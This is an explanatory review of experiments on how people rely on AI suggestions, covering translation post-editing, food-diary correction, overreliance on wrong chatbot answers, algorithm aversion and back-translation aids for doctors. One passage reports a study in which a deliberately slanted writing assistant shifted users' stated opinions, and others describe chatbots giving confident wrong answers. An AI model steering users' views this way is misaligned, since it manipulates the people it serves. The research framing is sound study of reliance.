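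Quality also improved. A tenth translator ranked the nine reviewed versions of each sentence, with ties allowed. The median rank was 1 when the reviewer had seen a suggestion and 2 when they had not, a statistically significant difference. Lin and colleagues think the suggestions helped reviewers notice errors they would otherwise have missed. Three reviewers said much the same, and one wrote that the suggestions make you "more sensitive for spotting similar errors".

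Five reviewers said that reliability was critical. One took longer to check each new suggestion because several earlier ones had been wrong, and also had to reread the entire sentence for errors the tool had missed. Reviewers have to check every suggestion if some suggestions are wrong, and they also have to check the text the tool left unchanged if it misses errors.

The model's recall was too low to spare reviewers that rereading. About 29% of the ASICS sentences needed a change. If each faulty sentence needs one edit and the model finds 9.4% of those edits, around 28% of the sentences without a suggestion are still faulty. The absence of a suggestion is therefore almost no evidence that a sentence is correct, and even a reviewer who trusted every suggestion would have to read every sentence. The tool could save a few seconds of typing per correction, but it would shorten the reading only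 if it found nearly all the errors, so that reviewers could safely skim the rest.

When reviewers suggested where the tool would help most, two wanted reliable warnings about missing punctuation, wrong numbers and recurring mistakes. Three suggested reminders of a customer's preferences, such as whether to hyphenate product names, which they otherwise had to look up or guess. These reminders can save time even if the tool has no other information, because they replace a search rather than a few keystrokes.

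Lin and colleagues randomised whether suggestions were hidden or shown, so that comparison is sound. But the reviewers chose which suggestions to decline, and they may have declined more on difficult sentences, or on sentences with several errors that they then had to fix by hand. The 841 milliseconds is therefore not a reliable measure of the time a bad suggestion wastes. Lin and colleagues propose that wrong suggestions distracted the reviewers, which is plausible, but to measure that they would need to insert wrong suggestions at random.

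The quality result depends on one judge, who had also reviewed the reference translations for ASICS. The judge was therefore well qualified to say whether a sentence followed the customer's conventions. But the model had learned from corrections to the same customer's texts, so it may have learned this judge's habits. The reviewers were also new to ASICS, so they may have gained more from a tool that followed its conventions than an experienced ASICS reviewer would have.

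### Telling the AI what to change

In all these studies, people typed their corrections or accepted ready-made ones. With a language model, people can also describe the change they want and let the model make it. If a German brochure addresses readers formally and the customer wants an informal tone, one instruction can replace dozens of manual changes to pronouns and verbs.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods for food diaries in *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction*. An AI system can estimate a meal's ingredients and calories from a photograph, but the photograph doesn't show what kind of milk is in a glass or how much oil went into the pan. The person who ate the meal often knows and can correct the entry.

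Thirty participants corrected food records with two tools. In the app MyFitnessPal, they made corrections by hand, searching a database for the right food and adjusting the portions. In a prototype the researchers built, they could say or type what was wrong, choose from a list of likely corrections, or pick a picture of the right portion. The prototype then produced a new record for them to check. If a user changed whole milk to unsweetened almond milk, for example, it also updated the calories and other nutrients.

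| | By hand | Telling the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for five meals | 318 s | 251 s |
| Average clicks for five meals | 43.7 | 21.4 |
| Median workload rating, 0–100 | 55.0 | 35.8 |
| Average error in calories per meal | 103 kcal | 72 kcal |

Participants took 21.0% less time and made 51.1% fewer clicks with the AI, and 27 of the 30 preferred it. Errors in protein, carbohydrate and fat did not differ significantly. Because clicks fell more than time, the average time per click was longer with the AI, at 11.7 seconds compared with 7.3 without it. Liu and colleagues could not separate the time people spent deciding what to say, waiting for the system and checking its work.

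The design favoured the AI method by giving participants a card that listed the ingredients and how the meal had been prepared, so they already knew the right answer except for the portion. The study therefore measured how quickly people could make a correction when they had little work to do to find the error. The order of the tasks may also have favoured the AI method. Every participant made the corrections by hand first, so they had practised on five meals before using the AI method, though they may also have been more tired by then. The researchers tried to limit the effect of this order by letting people practise both methods beforehand and by using different photographs for each.

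The two methods also used different apps and food databases, so some of the differences may come from MyFitnessPal's search or the prototype's better first estimate of a portion. A fairer test would have people make both kinds of correction in the same app, in random order.

When a user instructs the AI to make a correction instead of editing by hand, they also have to check the new version for changes they didn't request. Suppose a record has ten fields, and changing one by hand takes 12 seconds. Giving an instruction and waiting takes 30 seconds, and checking all ten fields at 3 seconds each takes another 30. The instruction is then faster only if more than five fields need correcting. If the app highlights the fields that changed, as Liu and colleagues suggest, the user can check only those, and the instruction is faster for four or more fields.

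### What remains after editing

Editing removes the errors a person notices, but much of the draft usually stays. In Green and colleagues' experiment, post-edited translations were significantly closer to Google's draft than unaided translations were, in all three languages. The translators still wrote something new, but they started from the machine's words and sentence structure and often had no reason to change them. This partly supports Lin's complaint about style. If thousands of translators start from the same system's drafts, their translations are likely to resemble each other more, even if each one is correct.

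The same happens when people write their own texts, as in Welzel and Vincent's experiment with the O. Henry story. Counting edits would not reveal this influence when writers type every word themselves, and a reader checking for errors might find nothing to correct.

The influence can extend to opinions. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to favour one side. These people could reject or edit every suggestion, but they were still more likely to argue for that side in their posts and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. The survey followed soon after the writing, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted.

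Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made their assistant one-sided, but a model can also have an unintended slant. Welzel and Vincent cite research that found AI-generated messages to be more positive in tone than people's own. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment with 118 people in India and the United States for their 2025 paper, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. The suggestions led the Indian participants to write in a more Western style, and the American participants gained more in efficiency. Writers whose habits differ from the model's have to either edit more or accept text that sounds less like their own.

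Welzel and Vincent tried to make this influence visible with a writing tool that shows, as people type, how closely their text resembles the AI's. They tested it with four students, who thought aloud as they wrote. The tool seemed to make the students more aware of what they were reusing, but a test that small cannot show whether the tool would change how people write.

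## Accepting suggestions that are wrong

A person who gives the same wrong answer as the AI might have made the same mistake without it. To find out whether the AI changed the person's answer, a researcher has to know what the person thought before seeing the suggestion.

### Answering before and after the advice

In one common kind of experiment, each participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. *Appropriate reliance* has a precise measure in such experiments, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates. It consists of two ratios:

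- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share of those cases in which the person's final answer is right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which the person's final answer is still right.

In an invented example, someone answers 100 questions and gets 60 right at first, while the AI gets 80 right.

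| First answer | AI's answer | Questions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

RAIR is 21/30, or 70%, and RSR is 6/10, or 60%. The person finishes with 77 right answers, more than the original 60 but fewer than the AI's 80.

Suppose the researcher had recorded only the final answers, and that the person and the AI made the same mistake whenever both were wrong. The person would appear to have followed 14 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, an overreliance rate of 70%. But the person switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one only four times. The other ten answers would have been wrong without the AI, and an experiment that collects one answer per question cannot distinguish these two cases.

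Two ratios are useful because a change in the system can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this with explanations that included examples. RAIR was higher with these explanations than with ones based only on features of the case, and RSR was lower than with no explanation. Both results were statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to show whether the differences were tiny or large.

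If RAIR in the invented example rose from 70% to 90% and RSR fell from 60% to 40%, the person would finish with 81 right answers instead of 77, despite resisting fewer wrong suggestions. With a weaker AI that was right in only 10 of the disagreements and wrong in 30, the same change would leave the person with four fewer right answers.

Experiments that collect only one answer, however, are closer to ordinary use than those that ask people for their own answer first, because people seldom write down an answer before they open a chatbot. Writing one down may also make them think harder or become attached to it.

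### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people completed 9,593 trials, each a single question. The questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

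Participants could use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory. Of its 359 participants, 121 had no chatbot and 238 did.

| Study 1 | Right answers |
|---|---|
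| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 14 points lower when it was wrong (Shaw and Nave round this to 15 in their summary). The study randomly assigned who had a chatbot and when it was wrong, so this is good evidence that wrong advice made people do worse than they would have done alone.

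News reports and summaries give different figures for how often people followed the wrong advice. All the figures in the next table leave out trials in which the person never opened the chat.

| Wrong-answer trials in which the person opened the chat | Followed the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Study 1 | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per question | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 80.0% |
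| Study 3, payment and feedback | 57.7% |
| All studies pooled | 73.2% |

In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, Shaw says that when people in Study 1 used the chat and it was wrong, they followed its advice about 80% of the time. They opened the chat on 52.8% of the trials in which it was wrong, so they followed wrong advice on about 42% of all the trials in which it was wrong (0.528 × 0.798).

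### Time limits, payment and personality

In Study 2, some participants had 30 seconds per question and others had no limit. On a question without the chatbot, 32.6% of those with the limit answered correctly, compared with 46.9% of those without it. The two groups followed wrong advice at similar rates, 72.3% and 74.6%, so the limit didn't clearly make people more willing to follow it.

The pooled analysis reports more "surrender" under time pressure, but it compares following a wrong answer with rejecting it and then getting the question right. A time limit makes correct answers rarer even among people who doubt the chatbot. The share of people who rejected the wrong answer but gave another wrong one rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%.

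In Study 3, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling right advice from wrong rather than more suspicious of all advice.

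| Study 3, right answers | Control | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| One question without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Participants with payment and feedback did better in every row, including the one without a chatbot. When the chatbot was wrong, they still scored about 19 points lower than they did unaided, compared with 12 points lower in the control group. Each person answered only one question unaided, so we shouldn't give that difference much weight, but there is no sign that payment and feedback reduced the loss.

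The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback mattered more. Either one gives people more reason to check, because errors matter more when money is at stake and feedback shows people that the chatbot is often wrong.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. In Study 1, the odds of following it were about 3.5 times as high for people whose trust was one standard deviation higher. If someone would otherwise follow wrong advice 80% of the time, that would raise the rate to about 93%. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test was associated with about a quarter of the odds, which would lower the rate from 80% to about 48%. In the pooled data, people who enjoy effortful thinking were also better at resisting wrong advice, but Study 1 alone showed no reliable effect on how often they followed the chatbot.

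These are correlations, and participants rated their trust after the test, so relying on the chatbot for several questions may have led some of them to report more trust.

### Whether this is "cognitive surrender"

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave propose calling AI a System 3. They define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person gives a tool part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole, as when using a calculator.

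The experiments count a trial as surrender if the person opened the chat and followed a wrong answer, and as offloading if the person rejected the wrong answer and got the question right. They don't measure how carefully the person checked the answer, so someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation carefully and missed the flaw counts as having surrendered. The data therefore show overreliance (accepting wrong answers) more clearly than automation bias (accepting them without checking enough).

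Many of these people would also have been wrong without help. The chatbot gave the wrong answers that the questions were designed to provoke, and participants without a chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong.

In Study 1, access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all trials, but people opened it on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot made no difference when people left it closed, opening it lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). So for every 100 times people opened the chat and saw a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 times and lost about 27 right answers. That loss is serious, but only about a third as large as the 80% figure suggests.

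It was also reasonable to follow the chatbot, because participants had no reason to expect that someone had instructed it to be wrong half the time. Even with equal numbers of right and wrong chatbot answers, it helped on average. The Study 1 group that had it was right about 51% of the time, compared with 46% for the group without it. At the same rates of use, a chatbot would have to be wrong on more than about 64% of questions before people did better without it.

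Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) repeats the point in an article about their work. There, Nave describes a good AI system as one that "helps you when it's right and doesn't harm you when it's wrong." A system can meet that standard only if its users have a high RSR, which people who defer by habit can't have, even when the habit is sensible.

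The results on confidence best support Shaw and Nave's concern, because people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those without it, though accuracy had risen by only about 5 points. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers. In Study 3, which measured confidence in each answer separately, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

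Other researchers have taken up the term. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies it to students who spent less time on maths problems and retained less knowledge, and argues that calculators and spreadsheets had no such effect. But students may also knowingly trade learning for speed, which isn't a failure to think. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Shaw and Nave did not test whether the chatbot's humanlike features led people to follow it.

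### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants were either right or wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied a third possibility, declining to answer, in five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that AI models were likely to get wrong, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that answered almost all of the questions incorrectly.

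| Share of questions people declined to answer | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% |
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, people could choose whether to see the AI's answer. In Study 4, the answer appeared automatically, like the AI summaries above search results, and the effect was about as large.

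People gave more answers with the AI but fewer correct ones. Without money at stake, 27.5% of answers were correct in the groups without AI and 9.2% in the groups with it. Some people with the AI must therefore have given up a correct answer, or stopped trying to remember one. Average confidence, which only Study 2 measured, was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it, or 37.7 and 73.5 when money was at stake.

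When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer, so they could expect to gain by answering only if they had more than a 50% chance of being right. In Study 2, people without AI were right on 33% of questions and wrong on about 46%, so they lost about 8 cents over six questions. People with AI were right on 17% and wrong on about 81%, so they lost about 38 cents.

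In Study 3, participants asked for advice less often when money was at stake (on 4.5 questions out of six, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't), and they got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but none of the three experiments that tested this found that it did.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI cannot have been sensible delegation because it was nearly always wrong, but this is true only in hindsight. Nobody warned the participants, and in the researchers' own checks, several leading models often answered most of these questions correctly. Someone who uses such a model every day could reasonably expect a good answer here too. The researchers say they have not tested whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right.

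Any plausible information gives people less reason to say "I don't know". The experiments had no group that got the same wrong answers from another person or a website, so they do not show whether AI suppresses doubt more than those sources do.

### Advice from an organisation's own chatbot

A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about the airline's own refund rules has a better reason to believe the answer than a participant in a film quiz has to believe an AI's suggestion. Blanchard and colleagues set out to review how people respond to false information from organisations' chatbots, but found few direct studies in real settings. Most of the 18 studies they summarised used other systems, such as AI search tools or simulated advice. We therefore don't know whether people check an organisation's chatbot less than they check its website.

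The review distinguishes two reasons a customer might suspect an answer. The answer may look wrong, for example because it contradicts something the customer already knows. Or the customer may know that a certain kind of content, such as a price, a policy or a citation, is often wrong or has serious consequences when wrong. The second kind of suspicion would be more useful because a false answer can sound as fluent as a true one, but none of the studies tested whether people check some kinds of content more carefully than others.

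General distrust of AI also seems to offer little protection. One experiment in the review reduced people's trust in AI as a source but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. In another, 77 people did tasks with a language model that sometimes gave them plausible false information. Those who relied on it most tended to skip reading the task and copy whole paragraphs, and they sometimes accepted false information even after hesitating over it.

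Organisations may also encourage the overreliance they warn against. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a company can post a disclaimer that its chatbot makes mistakes while advertising it as reliable. A customer who believes the advertisement will assume that somebody has already checked the answer.

### Lawyers and doctors

Professionals sometimes accept wrong suggestions even though they usually know enough to recognise an error and can lose their licence over one. Courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that do not exist, an error that anyone with access to a legal database could have found in a few minutes. By May 2026, a public database cited by Blanchard and colleagues listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving material that an AI system had invented. This count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI over the same period.

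Doctors have begun to use language models to draft replies to patients' messages. In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues gave primary-care doctors drafts that contained planted errors. Most of the doctors missed significant errors, as Medical Economics reported in *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A doctor who knows what a correct reply would be may still miss a mistake by reading a fluent draft too quickly, or by not opening the patient's record, where the mistake would be obvious. To know how much harm the drafts do, we would also need to know how many mistakes busy doctors make when they write the replies themselves.

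The problem is older than language models. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* cites a study by Lyell and colleagues of a clinical decision-support system, a program that advises on treatment. The error rate was 86.6% when the system was inaccurate and 58.8% when it was accurate. Since people made so many errors even with accurate advice, bad advice alone can't explain most of the 86.6%. The comparison also doesn't include an error rate for people working without the system, so we can't tell how much of the 28-point gap came from good advice preventing errors and how much from bad advice causing them.

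It is hard to make professionals more cautious about AI suggestions. In a randomised trial described by Blanchard and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT for diagnosis, and the standard warning that it can make mistakes did not change how much of its advice they took. Students may already know that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and the warning does not tell them which answer is wrong.

Relying on AI may also make doctors worse at catching its errors later. Shaw and Nave cite a study suggesting that doctors who regularly use AI during colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera, may become worse at performing them without it.

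### Rejecting suggestions that are right

Before chatbots, researchers worried at least as much about people who ignored good advice as about people who accepted bad advice. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term *algorithm aversion* for the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than a person. Someone who drops a forecasting program after one bad forecast and goes back to guessing may well make more mistakes.

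Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite effect, *algorithm appreciation*. People in their experiments often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible, because the aversion appeared after people saw an algorithm make a mistake, and most participants in the later experiments had not seen the algorithm fail.

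People also tend to give other people's advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research showing that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, although averaging the two estimates would be more accurate. If someone guesses that a building is 30 metres tall and an equally good judge says 60, the first person would settle on about 40, when 45 would be the better answer.

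This seems to contradict the experiments in which people followed a chatbot about 80% of the time, but differences between the tasks may explain it. In the older experiments, people usually made their own estimate first and could then move part of the way towards the advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure film may have no opinion of their own, and if the answer is a colour, they can't settle halfway between two options.

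Experts can be worse at using advice because they have opinions of their own and good reasons to hold them. In Logg and colleagues' research, experienced professionals who made forecasts as part of their work gave an algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Specialists may have become confident during years when no program could match them, and may stay confident after a program can do so.

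*Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that whether reliance is appropriate depends on how accurate the person and the program are relative to each other. Suppose an expert is right in 85 of 100 cases and a program in 95. The program is right in 14 of the 15 cases the expert gets wrong, and wrong in 4 of the 85 the expert gets right.

| What the invented expert does | RAIR | RSR | Right in the end |
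|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the program | 0% | 100% | 85 |
| Accepts half of its good corrections and none of its bad ones | 50% | 100% | 92 |
| Always follows it | 100% | 0% | 95 |
| Judges every disagreement correctly | 100% | 100% | 99 |

The expert in the second row never accepts a wrong suggestion but still does worse than someone who accepts everything. As programs become more accurate, there are fewer chances for overreliance and more for underreliance. But this example treats all mistakes as equally bad. Ignoring the program could be safer if following it in one of the four cases that only it gets wrong would kill a patient, and the expert's own mistakes are minor.

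Underreliance also appears in Shaw and Nave's experiments, which set out to study overreliance. In Study 2, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never. Without a time limit, they answered 51.5% of questions correctly. Those who used it more answered 80.0% correctly when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, an average of about 50%. Avoiding the chatbot therefore did not lower people's scores when it was right only half the time. If it had been right 80% of the time and the frequent users had behaved the same way, they would have scored about 68%, and the people who avoided it would have missed most of that benefit. The two groups chose how much to use the chatbot, so they may have differed in other ways too.

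Some researchers want systems to adapt as the user's trust changes. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations when trust is low. It hypothesizes that people will reject good advice less often, without an equal rise in how often they accept bad advice.

People can also fail to benefit from a good AI without rejecting its suggestions. In a trial that Blanchard and colleagues describe, 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group using their usual sources. Some may have ignored a correct suggestion, and others may never have received one because they left out a symptom they did not know was important.

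## When the user cannot check the output

Most people in these experiments could have caught the AI's errors with more time or care. But a doctor who uses Google Translate to translate a patient's discharge instructions from English into Chinese may be unable to catch errors, because many doctors cannot read Chinese.

This doctor lacks the knowledge to check the output. Other users have the knowledge but nothing to check the output against. Someone who reads an AI summary of a meeting they missed may understand every word, but without a recording or a colleague who was there, they cannot tell whether it is accurate. A reviewer who has to approve a 10,000-line code change by this afternoon may have the knowledge and the material to check it against, but not enough time to check it all.

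In the checking model, a person who lacks the necessary knowledge or access has almost no chance of catching an error, while too much output makes a full check take too much effort. More time would not help the doctor. A recording would help the person who missed the meeting, and someone with too much output can check a random sample. If 5% of a large batch is wrong, a sample of 60 items has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), so a clean sample is good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. Sampling only works if the person would recognise an error.

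### What people go by instead

The doctor cannot check the page but still has to decide whether to hand it over. People in this position can judge a text by how well it reads, how confident it sounds, how long and detailed it is, or the reputation of the system that produced it.

Length and good organisation are reasonable guides to the quality of human work, since a person who writes a long, well-organised answer has usually spent some time on it. But a language model can produce a long answer almost as easily as a short one, and its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. A confident tone doesn't help either if the system uses the same tone for every answer, as Shaw and Nave's chatbot did.

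Users can learn from a system's reputation how often it is right, but not which of its outputs are wrong. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 evaluation of Google's translations of discharge instructions. Most were accurate, but 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones risked clinically significant harm.

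A cue is useful only if it is much more common in correct outputs than in wrong ones. If 95% of the safe Chinese sentences and 90% of the harmful ones read smoothly, learning that a sentence reads smoothly lowers the chance that it is harmful only from 8% to 7.6%.

Checking a translation also takes knowledge that is split between two people. The doctor knows what the instructions should say but cannot read the Chinese. The patient can tell whether the Chinese reads well but not whether it matches what the doctor wrote, so both may miss a wrong dose in a fluent sentence.

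### Deciding whether to share a translation

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested four ways of helping people in the doctor's position. They recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and excluded one who failed the attention checks. Participants imagined wanting to share official COVID-19 information with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 translated sentences, they decided whether it was safe to share or needed review by a bilingual person, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the same sentence with one kind of help and decided again.

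Each group of 18 people had one of these aids:

- **Error highlights** marked suspect words in the Spanish text, with colours for minor, major and critical errors.
- **Explanations** from the language model Llama 3 described the quality of the translation in one or two sentences.
- **Back-translation** showed the Spanish text translated back into English by Google Translate.
- **A question-and-answer table** listed two or three questions about the English original. It gave one answer from the original and another from the back-translation, in orange if they matched and blue if they didn't.

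Five bilingual annotators had judged the sentences beforehand, and the researchers chose ten that were safe to share and ten that were not. The researchers used these judgements to count how many of each participant's decisions were right.

They measured appropriate reliance with *confidence-weighted accuracy*, which is the average score over all sentences. A right decision scores the confidence rating divided by 5, and a wrong one scores the negative of that amount. A wrong decision therefore scores −1 at a confidence of 5 and −0.2 at a confidence of 1. Someone who is right 70% of the time and always gives a confidence of 3 scores 0.24 (0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.6).

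| Aid | Right without it | Right with it | Confidence-weighted accuracy without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Explanations | 63.4% | 69.3% | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Every aid except the highlights produced a statistically significant improvement on both measures. Back-translation and the table raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points each, compared with about 6 for explanations. (The paper's figures of 18.7%, 16.1% and 9.3% for these gains are relative to the starting accuracy.)

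The highlights failed because they marked words in a language the participants could not read. One participant complained that the highlights did not explain what the marked words meant. Participants also rated them the least helpful and most mentally demanding of the four aids.

### Why comparing two English texts helped more

A user who cannot read Spanish cannot check an explanation that criticises a Spanish phrase, so the explanation is another suggestion they have to take on trust. With two English texts, the user can see a difference directly and decide whether it would matter to the neighbour. Ki and colleagues likewise argue that comparison helped because it left the judgement to the user.

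Their data on changed decisions fit this account. Each group made 360 decisions.

| Aid | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Good translations judged correctly | Bad translations judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 52 | 36 | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Explanations | 69 | 48 | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 68 | 26 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Question-and-answer table | 68 | 28 | 84.8% | 68.7% |

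Explanations helped people correct as many mistakes as back-translation or the table did, but they also led people to abandon far more right decisions. Ki and colleagues call this overreliance, because the person relied on the aid when their own first judgement was better.

Explanations did better than back-translation on bad translations. They were weaker on good translations, which accounted for 31 of the 48 correct decisions they led readers to overturn. Half of the good translations contained a minor flaw, such as a spelling mistake or odd word order. When an explanation mentions a real but harmless flaw, a reader may reject a sentence that bilingual annotators would happily share.

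The table's lead over explanations is less certain than Ki and colleagues report. They call it statistically significant, but their standard errors are about what we would get by treating all 360 decisions in a group as independent, when only 18 people made them. Intervals based on differences between people are wider and overlap (63% to 76% for explanations, 68% to 85% for the table), so chance could explain the gap. The group that got the table also had the best score before seeing any help.

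The experiment also had no group that judged each sentence twice without help, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. Its results apply to explanations from a 2024 model. A better model would probably criticise good translations less often, but readers still couldn't check its explanations.

Without any help, participants approved 73.3% of the good translations and about half of the bad ones. They may have picked up a few clues from names, numbers and words that look alike in English and Spanish. To see what the aids would do if bad translations were rarer than in the experiment, suppose that 50 out of 1,000 translated sentences are bad and people judge them as accurately as Ki and colleagues' participants did.

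| | Bad sentences shared | Good sentences held back |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 25 | 254 |
| Back-translation | 19 | 185 |
| Question-and-answer table | 16 | 144 |

Even with the best aid, people share about a third of the bad sentences, and four out of five of the sentences they send to a bilingual reviewer are fine. If nearly every sentence were good, people would probably become less suspicious, so they would send fewer good sentences for review but share more of the bad ones.

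### Where back-translation deceives

A back-translation has passed through the machine twice, and either pass can introduce an error. If the Spanish is right and the translation back into English is wrong, the user sees a problem that doesn't exist.

The opposite case, in which translating the text back repairs or hides an error in the first translation, is more dangerous. For example, Google's French draft of "train of thought" used the word for a railway train. Translated back word for word, it would become "train of thought" again, and an English reader would see a perfect match. Distinctions that English doesn't make also disappear. German has a formal and an informal word for "you", but both come back as "you", so an English speaker can't see that a letter addresses a customer too casually.

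The question-and-answer table can miss the same errors as back-translation because its second set of answers comes from the back-translation. It can also miss an error that none of its questions covers. If a translation changes "twice a day" to "once a day" and the questions are only about the medicine's name, all the answers will match.

A match can therefore give people unjustified confidence. In an experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, cited by both Mehandru and colleagues and Ki and colleagues, people used machine translation to book a hotel room in a language they did not speak. Seeing a back-translation made them much more confident but did not improve the translations.

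### Doctors and discharge instructions

Mehandru and colleagues tested back-translation on 28 sentences from emergency-department discharge instructions at the University of California, San Francisco, which they translated into Chinese with Google Translate. Three bilingual doctors judged whether each translation was adequate and how much harm it could cause. Then 65 doctors who knew no Chinese decided whether they would give each translation to a patient.

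All the doctors first judged the sentences without help. In a second round, 35 of them saw a back-translation and 30 saw a label from a *quality estimation* system, a model that scores a translation without a correct version to compare it with. The label described the translation as consistent with the original, keeping most of its meaning, or keeping only some of it.

The labels improved the doctors' decisions overall. Confidence-weighted accuracy rose from 11.2 to 19.6 among doctors who saw the labels, but barely changed among those who saw back-translations, from 7.9 to 8.6. However, the doctors with back-translations were much better at recognising dangerous errors.

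| What the sentence told the patient | Clinical risk of the translation | Right with back-translation | Right with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis was epilepsy, and which drugs to take | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| How often to take two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons had drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

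The quality system often missed these dangers. Of the nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk, it gave only two the lowest label. It labelled five as keeping most of the original meaning and two as fully consistent with it. A translation can keep most of the original meaning and still give the wrong dose. A back-translation at least shows the doctor what may have changed, and the doctor has the medical knowledge to see that it matters.

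The labels did better overall because they helped doctors accept good translations. The better choice of aid depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If holding back a translation means the patient waits ten minutes for an interpreter, a doctor should prefer the aid that catches more of the dangerous errors. If no interpreter is available and the patient would otherwise go home with nothing, rejecting a good translation can also do harm.

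After the experiment, doctors in the back-translation group were less confident about using their tool in clinical work (1.6 out of 5) than those in the label group (2.6). The back-translation group had caught more of the dangerous errors, and seeing garbled medical advice may have put them off machine translation altogether.

The results come from one language pair and a translation system that is now several years old. The researchers chose difficult sentences, and they asked the doctors to ignore legal rules and assume that an interpreter had already explained the instructions. In a real emergency department, a doctor might be more cautious for legal reasons, or less careful because other patients are waiting.

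### Critiques and debates for reviewers

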